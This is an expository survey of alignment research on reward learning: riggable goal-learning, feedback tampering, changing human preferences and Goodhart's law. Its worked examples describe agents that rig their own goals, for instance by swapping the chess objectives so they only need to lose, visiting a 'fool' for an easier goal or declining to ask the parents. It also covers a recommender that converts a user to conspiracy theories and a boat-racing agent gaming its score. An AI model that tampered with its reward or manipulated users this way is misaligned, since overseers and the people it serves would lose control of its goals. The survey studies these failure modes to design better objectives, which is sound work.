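An agent cannot push an unriggable process towards one goal on average, but it may still be able to attach the wrong goal to each situation. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides which side an agent plays in a chess game. If the coin lands heads, the agent plays white and earns 1 if white wins. If it lands tails, the agent plays black and earns 1 if white does not win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two goals without swapping the sides.

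With or without the swap, there is an even chance that the agent's goal will be for white to win, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap, the agent plays white when it wants white not to win, and black when it wants white to win. Either way it only has to lose, which is much easier to do on purpose than winning. Against an equally strong opponent, and ignoring draws, an agent that tries to win can expect a reward of about 0.5, while one that tries to lose can expect nearly 1. The swap reverses what the designers wanted. Unriggability does not prevent this, because the average over goals does not depend on which goal is paired with which side.

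Armstrong and colleagues show that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and they prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same average conclusions, and therefore the same best policy, if the set of possible environments is large enough. This is less reassuring than it sounds. In the career example with four equally likely pairs of answers, the matching process gives the world in which both parents would say banker the goal

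1.5 × (banker reward) − 0.5 × (doctor reward).

Neither parent would recommend this goal, which penalises the child for succeeding as a doctor. *Learning and manipulating learning* adds that the larger set may need to include impossible environments. Describing the chess agent's process in this way would not stop the agent from making the swap, because the best policy stays the same.

### Learning what would have happened

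A more useful result is a method for making any reward-learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that must maximise a goal written in an envelope. The agent cannot affect a goal that someone wrote an hour ago, but if the goal is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour's time, it can write its own. The method instead has the agent maximise the goal someone would have written in an hour's time if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but that message gives it no information about what would otherwise have been there.

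In general, the designer chooses a fixed default policy, π₀. The agent's goal is then whatever the original rule would have concluded if the agent had followed that policy:

P(R | η, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) P(R | h, ρ).

The agent's actual policy does not appear on the right-hand side, so its actions can only help it learn the goal, not change it.

For Nadia, the default might be a month of recommendations from a fixed mix of lessons, news and concerts. The service would pursue the goal it would have inferred from her clicks on that mix, so a taste for stunts that she had acquired from the service's own recommendations would not count. But the service would have to estimate how she would have responded to recommendations it never made. Its designers would also have to justify the mix, because a different one might have led to a different goal.

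### Asking in a small grid

Armstrong and colleagues tested ordinary and counterfactual agents in a simulated version of the career example, on a twelve-square grid. Some money is one square north of the agent's starting square, a stethoscope is one square south, the father is one square west and the mother is two squares east. Collecting the money gives a reward of 10 under the banker goal, collecting the stethoscope gives a reward of 1 under the doctor goal, and each move subtracts 0.1.

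The first parent an ordinary agent visits determines its goal, and until then it pursues an even blend of the two goals. The counterfactual agent has a default policy of walking to the mother, so its goal is always the one she would name. Armstrong and colleagues treat her answer as correct when they calculate the true scores. They trained the agents with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action by trial and error, and ran each set-up 1,000 times.

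| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent learns to do | Score by its own goal | True score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Visit the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Four pairs of answers, equally likely | Visit the father and follow his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
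| Both banker or both doctor, equally likely | Visit the father and follow his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor, the ordinary agent takes four extra moves to visit the mother, even though it has learned from earlier rounds what she will say. It does this because the rule gives it the banker goal only after the visit. Going straight to the money would have been better under both goals, so the agent sacrifices reward with certainty.

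When both parents would say doctor, the ordinary agent avoids asking either, because the answer would leave it with a goal worth at most 1. It keeps the even blend instead, under which the money is worth 5 (half of 10), and scores 4.9 after losing 0.1 for one move. Judged by the doctor goal, it has gained nothing and lost 0.1. Similarly, a video service that did well from a vague guess about Nadia's interests might have no reason to ask her what she wanted if her answer was likely to be harder to satisfy.

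When all four pairs of answers are equally likely, the ordinary agent asks the father because he is nearer. If the parents agree, which happens half the time, it scores 5.2 on average, just as it expects. If they disagree, it pursues the wrong goal and scores −0.3. Its overall average is therefore 2.45. The counterfactual agent walks further to ask the mother and scores 5.0.

These experiments show that a simple learning algorithm can learn the behaviour the theory predicts. On such a small grid, however, the results follow almost entirely from the rewards the designers chose, so they give little evidence of how often real systems would behave this way. The 2.45 figure also depends on treating the mother's answer as correct. If the father's answer were correct, the ordinary agent would score 5.2 and the counterfactual agent would be wrong whenever the parents disagreed.

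The pointless trip and the refusal to ask do not depend on which parent is right. The agent loses 0.4 by making the trip under either goal, and when it refuses to ask, both parents would have given the same answer. But the refusal depends on the even blend, which Armstrong and colleagues call the most obvious default. If the agent earned nothing from the money or the stethoscope until it asked, it would ask.

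### The cost of putting the goal out of reach

An agent with an uninfluenceable learning process cannot steer its goal, but its designers also lose some control. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. People decide whether to modify it partly based on what the agent does and shows them, so the agent can affect their decision.

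This result is awkward because the ability to correct mistakes was a large part of the reason for learning goals from people. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process must decide a great deal in advance. Even "ask a parent" requires definitions of "ask" and "parent" that a machine can apply, and Armstrong and colleagues leave that problem for others. They suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to specify and change.

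### Feedback tampering as a path in a diagram

Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use diagrams to describe much the same problem, which they call feedback tampering and count as one kind of reward tampering. An agent normally pursues its objective by changing the world, but one that tampers with its reward changes the objective to fit the world as it is.

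Their causal influence diagrams use squares for the agent's decisions, circles for events and diamonds for rewards. An arrow into an event or a reward shows what affects it, and an arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. When an agent learns from feedback as it acts, its actions can reach its reward by two kinds of path:

action → state of the world → reward

action → state of the world → feedback → reward

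Designers want the agent to earn reward by the path that doesn't go through the user's feedback. On the other path, the agent's action changes the situation in which the user gives feedback, and that feedback changes the agent's reward for later actions.

In Everitt and Hutter's diagram, an agent has an incentive to tamper if its actions can affect the feedback and the feedback can affect the reward by a path that bypasses the agent's later decisions. If every path from the feedback to the reward passes through those decisions, the feedback is useful only as information, so the agent has a reason to make it more informative but no reason to falsify it. In an uninfluenceable process, the reward depends on what the user wants, and the feedback only helps the agent find that out.

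In their example, an agent gathers rocks or diamonds for a user who wants diamonds. An expert has told the agent this, and it can take two more actions. For each, it can search for a diamond, which succeeds a quarter of the time; pick up a rock, which always succeeds; or visit a fool, who always says that the user wants rocks. The agent earns 1 each time it gathers what it was last told the user wants.

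An agent that searches for diamonds twice expects a reward of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Visiting the fool and then picking up a rock earns 0 + 1 = 1, so an agent that maximises reward visits the fool. An uninfluenceable agent that knows the fool's answers are worthless values this plan at 0, because the user never wanted rocks. A counterfactual agent whose default policy avoids the fool also values it at 0, so both of these agents search for diamonds.

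The agent's best choice depends heavily on how many steps it takes into account. With one action left, visiting the fool would earn nothing, so the agent would do better to search for a diamond. With ten left, it could expect 2.5 from searching for diamonds, but it could earn 9 by visiting the fool once and then collecting rocks. Changing the goal takes one step, and the agent benefits from the easier goal on every later step.

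Removing the incentive to tamper leaves other problems. An uninfluenceable agent needs a correct model of how feedback relates to what the user wants. If the model gives equal weight to feedback from the expert and the fool, the agent may consult both and average their answers. A counterfactual agent may ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the default policy. An agent seeking better information might also use unacceptable means, and Everitt and Hutter give the example of forcefully interrogating the user.

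The diagrams describe incentives, which indicate what an agent would do as it became more capable. Everitt and Hutter accept that a real system's behaviour also depends on its training algorithm, its data and chance. A system trained only briefly might never discover that it benefits from visiting the fool.

### Is rigging just another error in the proxy?

Putting the goal beyond an agent's control does not stop it from manipulating people. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* imagines an agent rewarded according to how much its human teacher smiles. The agent cannot change this goal, so the learning process is both unriggable and uninfluenceable. But the agent still has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with drugs that make people smile. The commenter concludes that the definition needs further constraints, perhaps ones that treat the teacher's state of mind separately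 from the rest of the environment.

The post itself shows that an AI can learn the wrong thing even through a sound learning process. It uses the puzzle of two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. The AI has to find out whether people prefer cake or death. If it immediately asks a guard at random and takes the answer as true, it is learning a fact about the world, even though it may have asked the liar.

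A more careful rule would have the AI work out which guard is honest and, once it is sure, ask him and adopt his answer. This rule is still riggable. Suppose the AI must be 99% sure before it asks, and it is now 98% sure. It expects the honest guard to say "cake", but death would be easier to provide. It can stop investigating, or it can take control of the guard and force him to say "death" before it reaches 99%.

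The smiling teacher and the lying guard are ordinary proxy errors, and someone who blames proxy errors for all manipulation can argue that rigging is one too. Let V be a goal fixed before the agent acted, and let U be the reward the agent receives under whatever goal it ends up with. An agent that rigs its learning process raises U by interfering with how U is produced. This is metric manipulation, which Manheim and Garrabrant class as a causal Goodhart effect. The rocks and diamonds example fits this description well, since visiting the fool and then picking up a rock gives a U of 1 and a V of 0. So does the agent that refuses to ask its parents, with a U of 4.9 and a V of −0.1.

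This reply is right about those examples but incomplete. A gap between U and V could open in any direction, whereas an agent that controls its learning process will move towards goals that are easier to satisfy. The two accounts also suggest different repairs. The expert's feedback about diamonds is already perfect, so trying to improve it would not help while the agent could still visit the fool afterwards.

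The reply also assumes that V exists before the agent acts and stays the same whatever the agent does. Everitt and Hutter ensure this in their example by fixing the user's preferences at the start, and Armstrong and colleagues do so in the grid example by declaring the mother's answer correct. But in their original career example, the child's goal is whatever the chosen parent says, so neither answer is wrong and there is no separate V that the learned goal could fail to match.

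A defender of the reply could point to the version with the penalty, where asking the mother is worse by 1 under both goals, so choosing to ask her looks like a mistake even to someone who does not know which goal is right. But this argument works only if one of the two goals, or some fixed blend of them, is right regardless of which parent the child asks. *Learning and manipulating learning* argues that observable facts alone do not establish what people prefer, and allows that "true" preferences may not exist. Without a goal fixed in advance, the defender cannot count either rigging or Nadia's new taste for stunts as an error in the proxy.

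## The view that there is no fixed target

The third view is that people may have no settled V for a system to drift away from. Nadia used to want to learn the guitar and now wants stunts, and Goodhart's law gives no reason to treat either desire as the true one.

The difficulty arises even without manipulation. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant must either overrule her current request or break a commitment she asked for, presumably because she expected to be tempted.

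Carroll and colleagues doubt that Alice has true values of which her two instructions are imperfect evidence, but their argument does not depend on that doubt. Even if she has such values, a system could recover them from inconsistent feedback only with an accurate model of every human bias, and could get them by asking only if it found Alice in a state of mind free of bias, which nobody ever reaches. In practice, it can learn only what she wants at one time and what she wants at another.

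### A model in which preferences change

Reinforcement learning usually represents a task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. This consists of the possible states of the world, the actions open to the agent, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a family of them. Their Dynamic Reward MDP is

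M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩.

S is the set of world states, A is the set of actions, and Θ is the set of cognitive states the person can reach. The transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability that action a will change the world state from s to s′ and the cognitive state from θ to θ′, so one action can change both the world and the person. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score a person in cognitive state θ would give to the step from s to s′ under action a.

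A person can score any step, including one that would happen only after she had changed. Nadia can say today what she thinks of spending next year watching stunts, and her answer may differ from the one she would give next year.

Carroll and colleagues call such a problem normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every cognitive state the person can reach. Formally, no policy π maximises

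E_π[Σ_t R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})]

for all θ in Θ at once. Different scores alone do not make a problem ambiguous. If Nadia liked lessons less after a year of stunts but still ranked a plan of lessons first, the service could follow that plan without choosing between her earlier and later selves.

Carroll and colleagues argue that designers cannot avoid choosing whose evaluation counts by treating the cognitive state as one more fact about the world and using a single reward function that depends on it. Scoring each step by what the person wants at that step is already such a choice, they argue, and one with bad consequences, while any other reading of the proposal leaves the choice open. They also prove that an ordinary MDP can represent any rule for scoring a whole history, including how the person changes along the way. Designers can therefore always write down a fixed target, but only after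 deciding whose evaluation counts.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes or keeps him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. In that state, Bob scores inaction at 10 and conspiracy theories at −100. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores inaction at −100 and conspiracy theories at 100.

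Natural Bob would want the system never to show him the theories, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist. Influenced Bob would want it always to show them, even if he were to stop being one. No policy is best for both, so the designers must decide whose scores to add up. With θ_t for Bob's cognitive state at step t and H for the number of steps, they could choose

real-time reward: Σ_t R_θ_t(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),

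final reward: Σ_t R_θ_H(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), or

initial reward: Σ_t R_θ_0(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).

Real-time reward rates what the system does at each step by Bob's opinion at that step. Final reward rates all the steps by his opinion at the end, and initial reward rates them all by his opinion at the start. The totals over three steps are as follows.

| Bob at the start | What the system does | Real-time reward | Final reward | Initial reward |
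|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Nothing | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Natural | Shows conspiracy theories | 100 | 300 | −300 |
| Conspiracy theorist | Nothing | −80 | 30 | −300 |
| Conspiracy theorist | Shows conspiracy theories | 300 | 300 | 300 |

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state. Under real-time reward, the first conspiracy theory yields −100, because Bob still judges it by his natural preferences. He is then a conspiracy theorist, so the next two yield 100 each. The total over three steps is 100, against 30 for doing nothing, so the system does best by converting him. Over two steps, conversion would yield −100 + 100 = 0 and inaction would yield 20, so conversion is better only from three steps onwards. A recommender that uses reinforcement learning to maximise total clicks has much the same incentive.

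Final reward favours conversion even more strongly. Converting Bob is worthwhile even with a single step, because the system then receives a reward of 100 from the converted Bob. Carroll and colleagues liken this to the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback, in which people judge an answer only after reading it.

A lower score from natural Bob would only delay the point at which conversion gives the higher total. A critic might say that someone who dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist should score it far below −100, but even at −1,000, conversion would give the higher total from thirteen steps onwards. To prevent this at every length, natural Bob would have to keep lowering his score as the number of steps grew. Carroll and colleagues point out that influenced Bob could then raise his own scores, and the two could go on like this without end. Adding the scores also assumes that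 100 points from one Bob are worth as much as 100 from the other, which is disputed.

### Reward lock-in

The effect of optimising initial reward depends on Bob's state when developers learn his reward function. If he is in his natural state, the system leaves him alone, which looks like the right result. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, the system does best by showing him conspiracy theories for ever. If he later returned to his natural state and asked it to stop, the system would convert him back. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, because the system holds a person to the evaluations he had when developers learned his reward function.

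A more realistic case is a therapy chatbot whose developers learn a reward function from a user who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage those patterns, even if the user would otherwise have come to question them. Retraining it periodically might not help, because if the chatbot has kept the user in the same state of mind, the user will give the same answers again.

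Lock-in can also be a matter of degree. In a model by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, each user has a personal assistant that keeps a running estimate of her values. Her values move towards those that suit current social conditions, while the assistant pulls them back towards its estimate, which is always slightly out of date. If conditions change at a steady speed v, she ends up behind them by

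v × (α + λ) / (λw),

where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast it updates its estimate, and w is how fast she learns from her surroundings. With the default settings of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05, she is 40v behind. Without the pull, she would be 20v behind.

The gap between the user's values and the assistant's estimate is v/λ, however strong the pull is. A developer who checked only how closely the assistant matched its user would therefore not see that it was holding the user back. In this model, faster updating reduces the lag, which falls towards 20v as λ grows. Tomašev and colleagues also simulated 1,000 users after a sudden change in conditions. Users with a weak pull (0.1) recovered quickly, but those with a strong pull (0.5) remained badly adapted and kept using their assistants heavily.

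These results follow closely from the assumptions. The model's assistant can pull its user back towards her past values but cannot introduce her to new ones. The model also assumes that there is a best set of values for each moment, so it does have a target, although a moving one. Tomašev and colleagues accept that people can have a moral duty to resist what their society rewards rather than adapt to it.

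### The reluctant poet

Helping someone satisfy his initial preferences can even change those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In the example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does nothing about it, although his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would dislike the life.

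An assistant that maximises initial reward will push Derek into poetry and keep him there, because that is what he wanted at the start. But this changes Derek from someone ambitious into someone who wants to stop, and he then gives each further step a score of −10.

The assistant gains nothing from the change in Derek's preferences, which is only a side effect of fulfilling his ambition. Carroll and colleagues still count this as an influence incentive, because every optimal policy leaves him with different preferences than he would have if the assistant did nothing. Their definition is broader than the one behind Everitt and Hutter's diagrams, which are used to find cases where an agent benefits from changing the feedback. An agent with no reason to tamper with its goal may therefore still change the person the goal came from.

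An assistant that optimises real-time reward leaves Derek alone, because his later unhappiness counts against pushing him. Carroll and colleagues think this is better for Derek, just as they think it is better not to convert Bob, but they present both judgements as their own and expect some readers to disagree. Someone who thinks a great ambition is worth some misery might want the assistant to push Derek.

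### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, most of which resemble methods that researchers already use or have proposed.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step, for that step | Converts Bob, because later approval outweighs his first objection |
| Final reward | The person at the end, for every step | Ignores all earlier objections, so it converts Bob even in one step |
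| Initial reward | The person at the start, for every step | Locks in the starting preferences, or makes Derek an unhappy poet |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have been at each step without the system | Gives up on improving her preferences, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, using only policies that leave her preferences to develop as they would have without the system | Rules out welcome influence and may allow little beyond inaction |
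| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Makes the system less capable, and still favours some immediate influence |
| Privileged reward | One cognitive state that the designers consider correct | Requires them to choose it, and can still move the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every cognitive state the person can reach | May allow only inaction |

Natural shifts reward fails in Derek's case because he would have stayed ambitious if the assistant had done nothing, so the objective keeps scoring every step as the ambitious Derek would. Myopic reward fails in another of the paper's examples, where a system that considers only the next step picks clickbait that pleases a reader at once but leaves her disillusioned with later recommendations. Constrained real-time reward avoids all these mistakes, but it would also stop a therapy chatbot from changing how a patient thinks,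 which is the chatbot's purpose.

### Influence that nobody would object to

ParetoUD is an attempt by Carroll and colleagues to allow good influence without having to define it. They call a policy unambiguously desirable (the "UD" in the name) if every cognitive state the person can reach rates it at least as highly as inaction:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ.

Here EU_θ(π) is the total score that a person in cognitive state θ would expect to give policy π, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. ParetoUD then selects a passing policy that no other passing policy outscores in one cognitive state without scoring lower in another.

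Only inaction passes the test for Bob. Over three steps, natural Bob scores inaction at 30. Replacing one step of inaction with a conspiracy theory would lower his total to 10 + 10 − 100 = −80, so he would object. Influenced Bob would object to inaction, which he scores at −300, but his objection has no effect because the test compares every policy with inaction, and inaction can't be worse than itself.

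Kanwal and Tran (2026) conclude in *Constructive Alignment* that the test would often recommend doing nothing in real situations. This is a serious drawback, but the test does allow some influence. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always drinks one unit less than he aims for. His assistant can raise his target to three by making him more anxious about dehydration, so that he drinks two. Every version of Charlie prefers this to inaction, and ParetoUD selects it.

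Charlie may not feel any better off. He scored his situation at −1 when he drank one unit and aimed for two. Now that he drinks two units, aims for three and worries about it, he scores it at −5. The test does not detect this loss because it checks how each version of Charlie compares the two outcomes, not whether he feels worse than he did before. It is therefore arguably too lenient with Charlie, though it can be too strict with Bob. Carroll and colleagues mark Charlie's case as hard to assess.

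### Several models of one person

Bob's reward functions conflict, but he has only one at a time. On a more radical view, a person may not have a single set of values even at one moment. A system that infers values from behaviour has to decide which actions count as mistakes, as with the tired driver. It also has to decide what to do when a person contradicts herself and how her wishes extend to situations she has never met. Different decisions lead to different values, and on this view no further fact makes one set of decisions correct.

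Suppose that, early on, Nadia clicks on a stunt clip at midnight after planning to practise the guitar. If a model assumes that every click is a deliberate choice, her behaviour implies that she prefers stunts. If it assumes that she makes plans and sometimes lapses, the same behaviour implies that she wants to learn the guitar and is tired. A third model might represent her as having two sets of desires that alternate. Each model explains some of her behaviour, and she might recognise herself in any of them.

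The usual version of Goodhart's law, or absolute Goodhart, compares a system's goal with a fixed V. Relative Goodhart compares it with the values inferred under different reasonable models of a person. A system fails in the relative sense when it optimises the values inferred under one model and does badly on those inferred under another.

Some failures are obvious even without a fixed V. OpenAI once trained an agent to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, and the agent drove in circles collecting bonuses, crashing and catching fire, without ever finishing the race. On any sensible model of the designers, they wanted the boat to finish. The false promise to teach Nadia any song in a week is nearly as clear a failure. We can distinguish it from a good lesson if we model Nadia as a person with beliefs and desires, but not if we only predict when she will press thumbs-up. Reasonable models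 of her differ about her later love of stunts, and relative Goodhart provides no way to choose between them.

If Nadia prefers apples in one setting and crisps in another, a system can still serve her, as long as she is consistent within each setting and knows which setting she prefers. But people are also inconsistent within a single setting, as Nadia is at midnight, so the system still has to choose a model to interpret her behaviour. Asking her how she would like others to interpret her doesn't help much, because although her answer is useful evidence, the system needs a model to interpret that too.

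A stronger objection is that V may exist even if it is difficult to infer. That is correct, and some of the argument concerns only the difficulty. The objector can add that Goodhart's law describes the best case, in which there is a true V to aim for, and that the danger is, if anything, greater without one. This defends the law as a warning, but is less successful in defending it as an explanation. Without a fixed V, the statement that U exceeds V has no definite meaning, and there is no Var(V) to put into the formula from Gao and colleagues for how much of a gain is real.

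### Limits on how far a system may change someone

If there is no settled target, designers might instead limit what a system may do to a person's preferences. Kanwal and Tran start from evidence that people partly form their preferences while choosing and answering questions. People view a medical treatment more favourably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even if the probabilities are the same. After choosing between two options, people often value the chosen one more than before, especially if their initial preference was weak. A system that interacts with someone for months will therefore influence their preferences, whether or not its designers want it to.

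They propose five constraints on a policy that pursues the best estimate of a person's well-being. The policy should not set her short-term wants against her long-term commitments, and she should endorse the result in retrospect. Its influence on her should stay within limits, and it should not make her factual beliefs less accurate. When the estimate of what she wants is uncertain, the policy should keep her options open.

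The limit on influence compares the person's expected preferences under the system's policy π with her expected preferences under a baseline policy π₀. With d as a measure of distance, the gap at time t is

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t]),

and a policy is admissible only if

Σ_t Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max for every t.

B limits the total amount of influence. Kanwal and Tran describe δ_max as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it limits how far the person may be from the baseline at any one time.

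Suppose Nadia's taste for stunts is measured on a scale from 0 to 1 and would have stayed at 0.2 under the baseline. If the budget B is 1 and δ_max is 0.1, the service could raise her taste to 0.25 but not to 0.4. At 0.25, the gap of 0.05 counts every week, so the budget runs out after twenty weeks. The same limit applies to good influence. A music teacher who gave a pupil a lasting love of Bach would eventually exceed the budget, unless the baseline already included such a teacher.

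The formula also has a weakness similar to that of unriggable learning processes, because it compares only averages. A policy that was equally likely to make someone love a political party or hate it could leave her expected opinion the same as in the baseline, so the formula would measure no influence. Measuring the distance between the full distributions of possible outcomes would fix this.

The requirement that the person endorse the result afterwards shares the main fault of final reward, since Bob the conspiracy theorist would endorse his conversion. The limit on influence and the rule about factual beliefs have to prevent that. Their success depends on the baseline, the distance measure and the size of the budget, and Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that these choices reflect normative commitments. They allow a human tutor as the baseline in education. They also concede that no intervention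 is an inadequate baseline where a person's existing path is harmful, as with addiction.

### Whether some preferences deserve priority

Many people will feel that Bob's case is not really ambiguous, because conspiracy theories are mostly false. The scores he gives as a conspiracy theorist therefore rest on mistakes, and his natural preferences should count for more. Carroll and colleagues leave room for this reply. They think it would be strange to treat a change in someone's beliefs as a change in her reward function, and they mention an objective that scores each step as the person would if her beliefs were correct. By that standard, Bob's conversion is an ordinary proxy error, much like the hidden installation failure that Lang and colleagues analysed.

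Correcting people's beliefs resolves fewer of the other cases. Derek knows from the start that poetry might not make him happy, and wants it anyway. If Nadia has come to love stunts without any false beliefs about them or her own talent, correcting her beliefs will not restore her wish to learn.

A more ambitious proposal gives priority to what a person would want on reflection. In 2004, Yudkowsky suggested aiming for what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. The ideal observer in philosophy, who is fully informed, impartial and calm, is a similar idea. Carroll and colleagues treat such proposals as forms of privileged reward. They object that nobody can enter these ideal states to give feedback, and that choosing one as the standard is a normative decision. There is also more than one way to idealise a person. Nadia might return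 to her lessons if she understood music better, or give them up for good if she understood how many hours they would take.

Another possibility is to divide authority among a person's past, present and expected future selves. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who argues that a person whose values change should be guided by a weighted combination of these selves' values. Someone still has to choose the weights. A system that can influence the person also affects which future selves she will have, so it could create selves that are easy to satisfy and then include their values in the combination.

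Carroll and colleagues also argue that the scores alone cannot settle whether a system should influence someone. Diana is lying on the couch, tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and inaction at 10. Once she has exercised and has more energy, she scores nudges at 100 and inaction at −100. Her scores are the same as Bob's, and the actions change her in the same way they change him. Someone who thinks the trainer should nudge Diana and the other system should leave Bob alone cannot get both results from a rule based only on the scores and how they change.

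The numbers may leave out something important, such as the fact that exercise is good for Diana and conspiracy theories are bad for Bob. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might distinguish the two cases, but they doubt that designers could collect everything relevant for a system that works across hobbies, politics and health, where they cannot inspect each case by hand. Whoever decides what to include in the fuller description also decides which influence is legitimate.

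That decision need not be arbitrary. Almost everyone would protect Bob, and Carroll and colleagues take some comfort that people help one another in acceptable ways without any theory of changing selves. Whether the influence is covert is one guide here too, since Diana can see the nudge and ignore it, while Nadia has little chance to notice the slow change in her recommendations. Nadia may also have views about which changes she would welcome, and a designer could ask for them before the service starts. But those views can change too, and a service that shapes what she likes may also shape which kinds of influence she will accept.

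## The view that pressure does harm only under certain conditions

The fourth view again treats V as fixed, and holds that pressure on U makes V worse only under certain conditions. In Yudkowsky's example with a normal distribution, pressure on U never makes V worse, and training may never reach the reversed pairs of policies that Skalse and colleagues proved to exist. On this view, Goodhart's law alone is not enough to predict drift, and anyone who expects drift has to specify which facts about the proxy, the search and the person would produce it.

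### Backing the more likely goal

Suppose Nadia's video service has ten slots to fill. It assigns a probability of 0.51 to her wanting lessons and 0.49 to her wanting stunts. A video of the right kind is worth 1 and a video of the wrong kind is worth 0. The service cannot learn more about her, and switching between kinds wastes one slot. Ten lessons then have an expected value of 5.1 and ten stunts 4.9, while any mixture is worth less than 4.6. The service should show only lessons, even though she is almost as likely to want stunts.

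Someone who cared only about stunts could have accepted this rule in advance, although it looks like Goodhart's law because the service treats a slightly better guess as certain. Before she knew which goal would be judged likelier, backing the likelier one gave her an even chance of all ten slots, worth 5 on average, while an equal share gave her 4.5. The rule is bad only if the designers have information that they have not given the service.

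They may know that the true goal tends to look unlikely, because learning methods often favour simple goals and what people value is complicated. If the true goal would come out behind nine times in ten, the rule gives it one slot on average, while sharing gives it 4.5.

They may also know that the true goal is hard to satisfy. Suppose the probability that Nadia wants lessons rises to 0.7, but each stunt earns 3 under the stunt goal while each lesson still earns 1 under the lesson goal. Ten lessons are now worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 and ten stunts 0.3 × 30 = 9, so the service shows stunts although it thinks she probably wants lessons. The service has drifted toward an easy target without deceiving her or influencing what it learns about her. If the goals are rescaled so that the best possible result counts as 10 under each, ten lessons are worth 7 and ten stunts 3, and the service shows lessons again.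 Every method of rescaling introduces distortions, but they are probably smaller than this one.

The best plan also depends on diminishing returns. If n lessons are worth √n under the lesson goal, and stunts work the same way, the best plan at the original odds is close to five of each, ignoring the penalty for switching. A service designed as if every extra lesson were worth as much as the first would still show ten lessons.

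An option that serves both goals reduces the problem. A funny lesson worth 0.7 under one goal and 0.5 under the other has an expected value of 0.60, compared with 0.51 for the ordinary lesson. But an option worth 1.5 under the lesson goal and −0.1 under the stunt goal has a higher expected value still, 0.72, and it leaves Nadia worse off if she wanted stunts.

The example holds only if the service cannot learn more. If it can ask Nadia, it should usually do that before committing ten slots to a guess.

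### Why a proxy should disappoint

A proxy and a goal can part in either direction. Take any V that agrees with U in ordinary circumstances and falls behind it under pressure, and define another goal,

V′ = 2U − V.

When U and V are both 10, V′ is also 10. If pressure raises U to 20 while V reaches only 12, V′ reaches 28. If U then rises to 30 and V drops to 5, V′ rises to 55. For someone whose true goal was V′, optimising the proxy U would work far better than expected. For every pair with a Goodhart problem, there is a pair with the reverse problem, so the logic of proxies alone cannot explain why optimising them works worse than expected.

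Some reverse cases are natural. If U is the natural logarithm of V, a rise in U from 2 to 3 means V rises from about 7 to about 20. In this way, a conservative measure of success can understate large gains.

One reply is that Goodhart's law concerns any gap between the proxy U and the true value V. That makes the law nearly trivial, since the best way to maximise V is to optimise for it directly. People who cite the law as a warning usually mean that V will eventually fall, and this needs a further argument.

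A better reply comes from statistics. Two quantities are usually unrelated unless something connects them. A powerful search pushes U far beyond the conditions where anyone has observed the connection, so by default the connection breaks and V returns to its average. V′ is an exception only because its definition includes U, and human values are unlikely to include a term for whatever the company happened to measure. But this argument only gives a reason to expect V to return to its average, not to fall below it.

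### What the proxy leaves out

Limited resources can make V fall further. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which the world has several features, each of which requires resources, and the proxy includes only some of them. Maximising the proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible value, because the optimiser can reduce any omitted feature that is still above its minimum and use the freed resources to increase one that the proxy includes.

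Neth's example has two non-negative features, x and y. The true value is x + y, the proxy is x, and the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The true value is highest, at about 6.64, when both features are about 3.32. Maximising the proxy leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. Starting from (3, 3), this reduces the true value from 6 to 4.25. Starting from (2, 2), it raises the true value from 4 to 4.25, even though y falls to zero.

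Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offered a condition under which optimisation eventually becomes harmful. Neth objects that this condition guarantees harm only if the omitted features can fall low enough, and that it excludes any true value with a limit on how bad things can get. He proposes a condition he calls Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every achievable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Fully optimising the proxy must then leave people worse off than when they started.

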